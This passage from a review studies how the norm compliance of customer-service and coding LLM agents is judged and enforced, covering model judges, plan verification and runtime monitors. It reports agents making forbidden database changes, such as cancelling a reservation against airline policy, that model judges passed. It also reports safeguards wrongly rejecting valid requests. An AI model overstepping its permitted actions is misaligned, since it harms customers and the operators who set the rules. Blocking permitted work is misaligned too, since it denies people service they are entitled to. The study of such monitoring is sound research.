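The two judges agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, but they would have agreed on just over half if each had flagged as many agents as it did at random. V missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger judge found and wrongly flagged far fewer agents, so the true number of violations is probably higher than reported. This assumes that the stronger judge was right, but both judges are language models from the same developer and may overlook the same things.

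Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared model judges with people. The agents handled customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and could change database records. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the model judge passed the episode.

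Two people labelled 120 episodes, and human review confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of them. The model judge passed at least 10 of these 11, even when it was given the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. When given the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

A simple program caught all 11 by comparing only whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the benchmark supplies the program with the right answer for each task, while a real airline would have to work it out from its policy. Still, for a norm about a definite action, checking the database record seems more reliable than asking a model whether the conversation went well, though nobody has a comparable check for deceptive advertising.

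Im's judge also gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of 2,160 episodes. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%, so a judge can evidently repeat the same mistakes consistently.

### Putting a filter around the model

A designer can let the language model propose actions and have a separate program decide which ones are allowed. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design for teams in which people and agents write software together. Each norm has an antecedent and a consequent, and names the agents involved. For instance, once the coding agent has finished a task, the testing agent must test the code for privacy leaks.

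A component called the normative reasoner would apply the norms at three stages. It would first reject or revise goals that require a violation, such as storing users' input where a privacy norm forbids it. It would then filter the plans for the remaining goals. If a norm forbids writing secret access keys directly into code, for example, the agent would have to choose a plan for a login system that avoids this. Finally, it would monitor the agent's actions in case a permitted plan goes wrong, as when a faulty setting causes a program to record users' internet addresses. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agents, but they leave the normative reasoning and all experiments on it to future work, so they have not yet tested whether their agents keep to norms.

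*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) tests a similar idea. Its system requires a language model to write a complete plan before it acts, in a format that a program can analyse. Suppose an airline's policy is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown. The program looks for any path through the plan that reaches a cancellation without this check. It also verifies that the plan cannot get stuck halfway. If it finds a fault, the model has to repair the plan. Because the model may still depart from its plan, a monitor also checks every step during execution and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can use the plan to see how to continue.

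He and colleagues ran this system on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no violations. The best alternative complied in at most 93% of cases. Perfect compliance is expected from this design, since the monitor blocks whatever the rules forbid. The gain in task completion, 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative, is more informative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise reports that blocking forbidden steps can raise an agent's success rate, because a wrong change to a database may make the task impossible.

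The guarantee covers only the formal rules. In Soteria, a language model drafts these rules from the written policy, and people then check them clause by clause. The rules can cover only what is visible in the agent's sequence of operations, so this filter would not block a misleading advertisement.

A monitor that can only stop an agent can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation occurs at a definite step. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) attributes this result to a 2000 proof by the computer scientist Fred Schneider. Such a monitor can stop an agent from cancelling a reservation, but it cannot make the agent issue a refund. To do that, it would have to insert actions of its own, as the mechanism for the rescue robots did when it sent an overdue report.

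A filter also needs the right information. Im tried three safeguards that could intervene before an agent changed the database. One checked the evidence, one asked the agent to correct a rejected change, and one handed the case to a person. Without safeguards, 11.1% of episodes had a forbidden change, and none of the three reduced this rate significantly. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.
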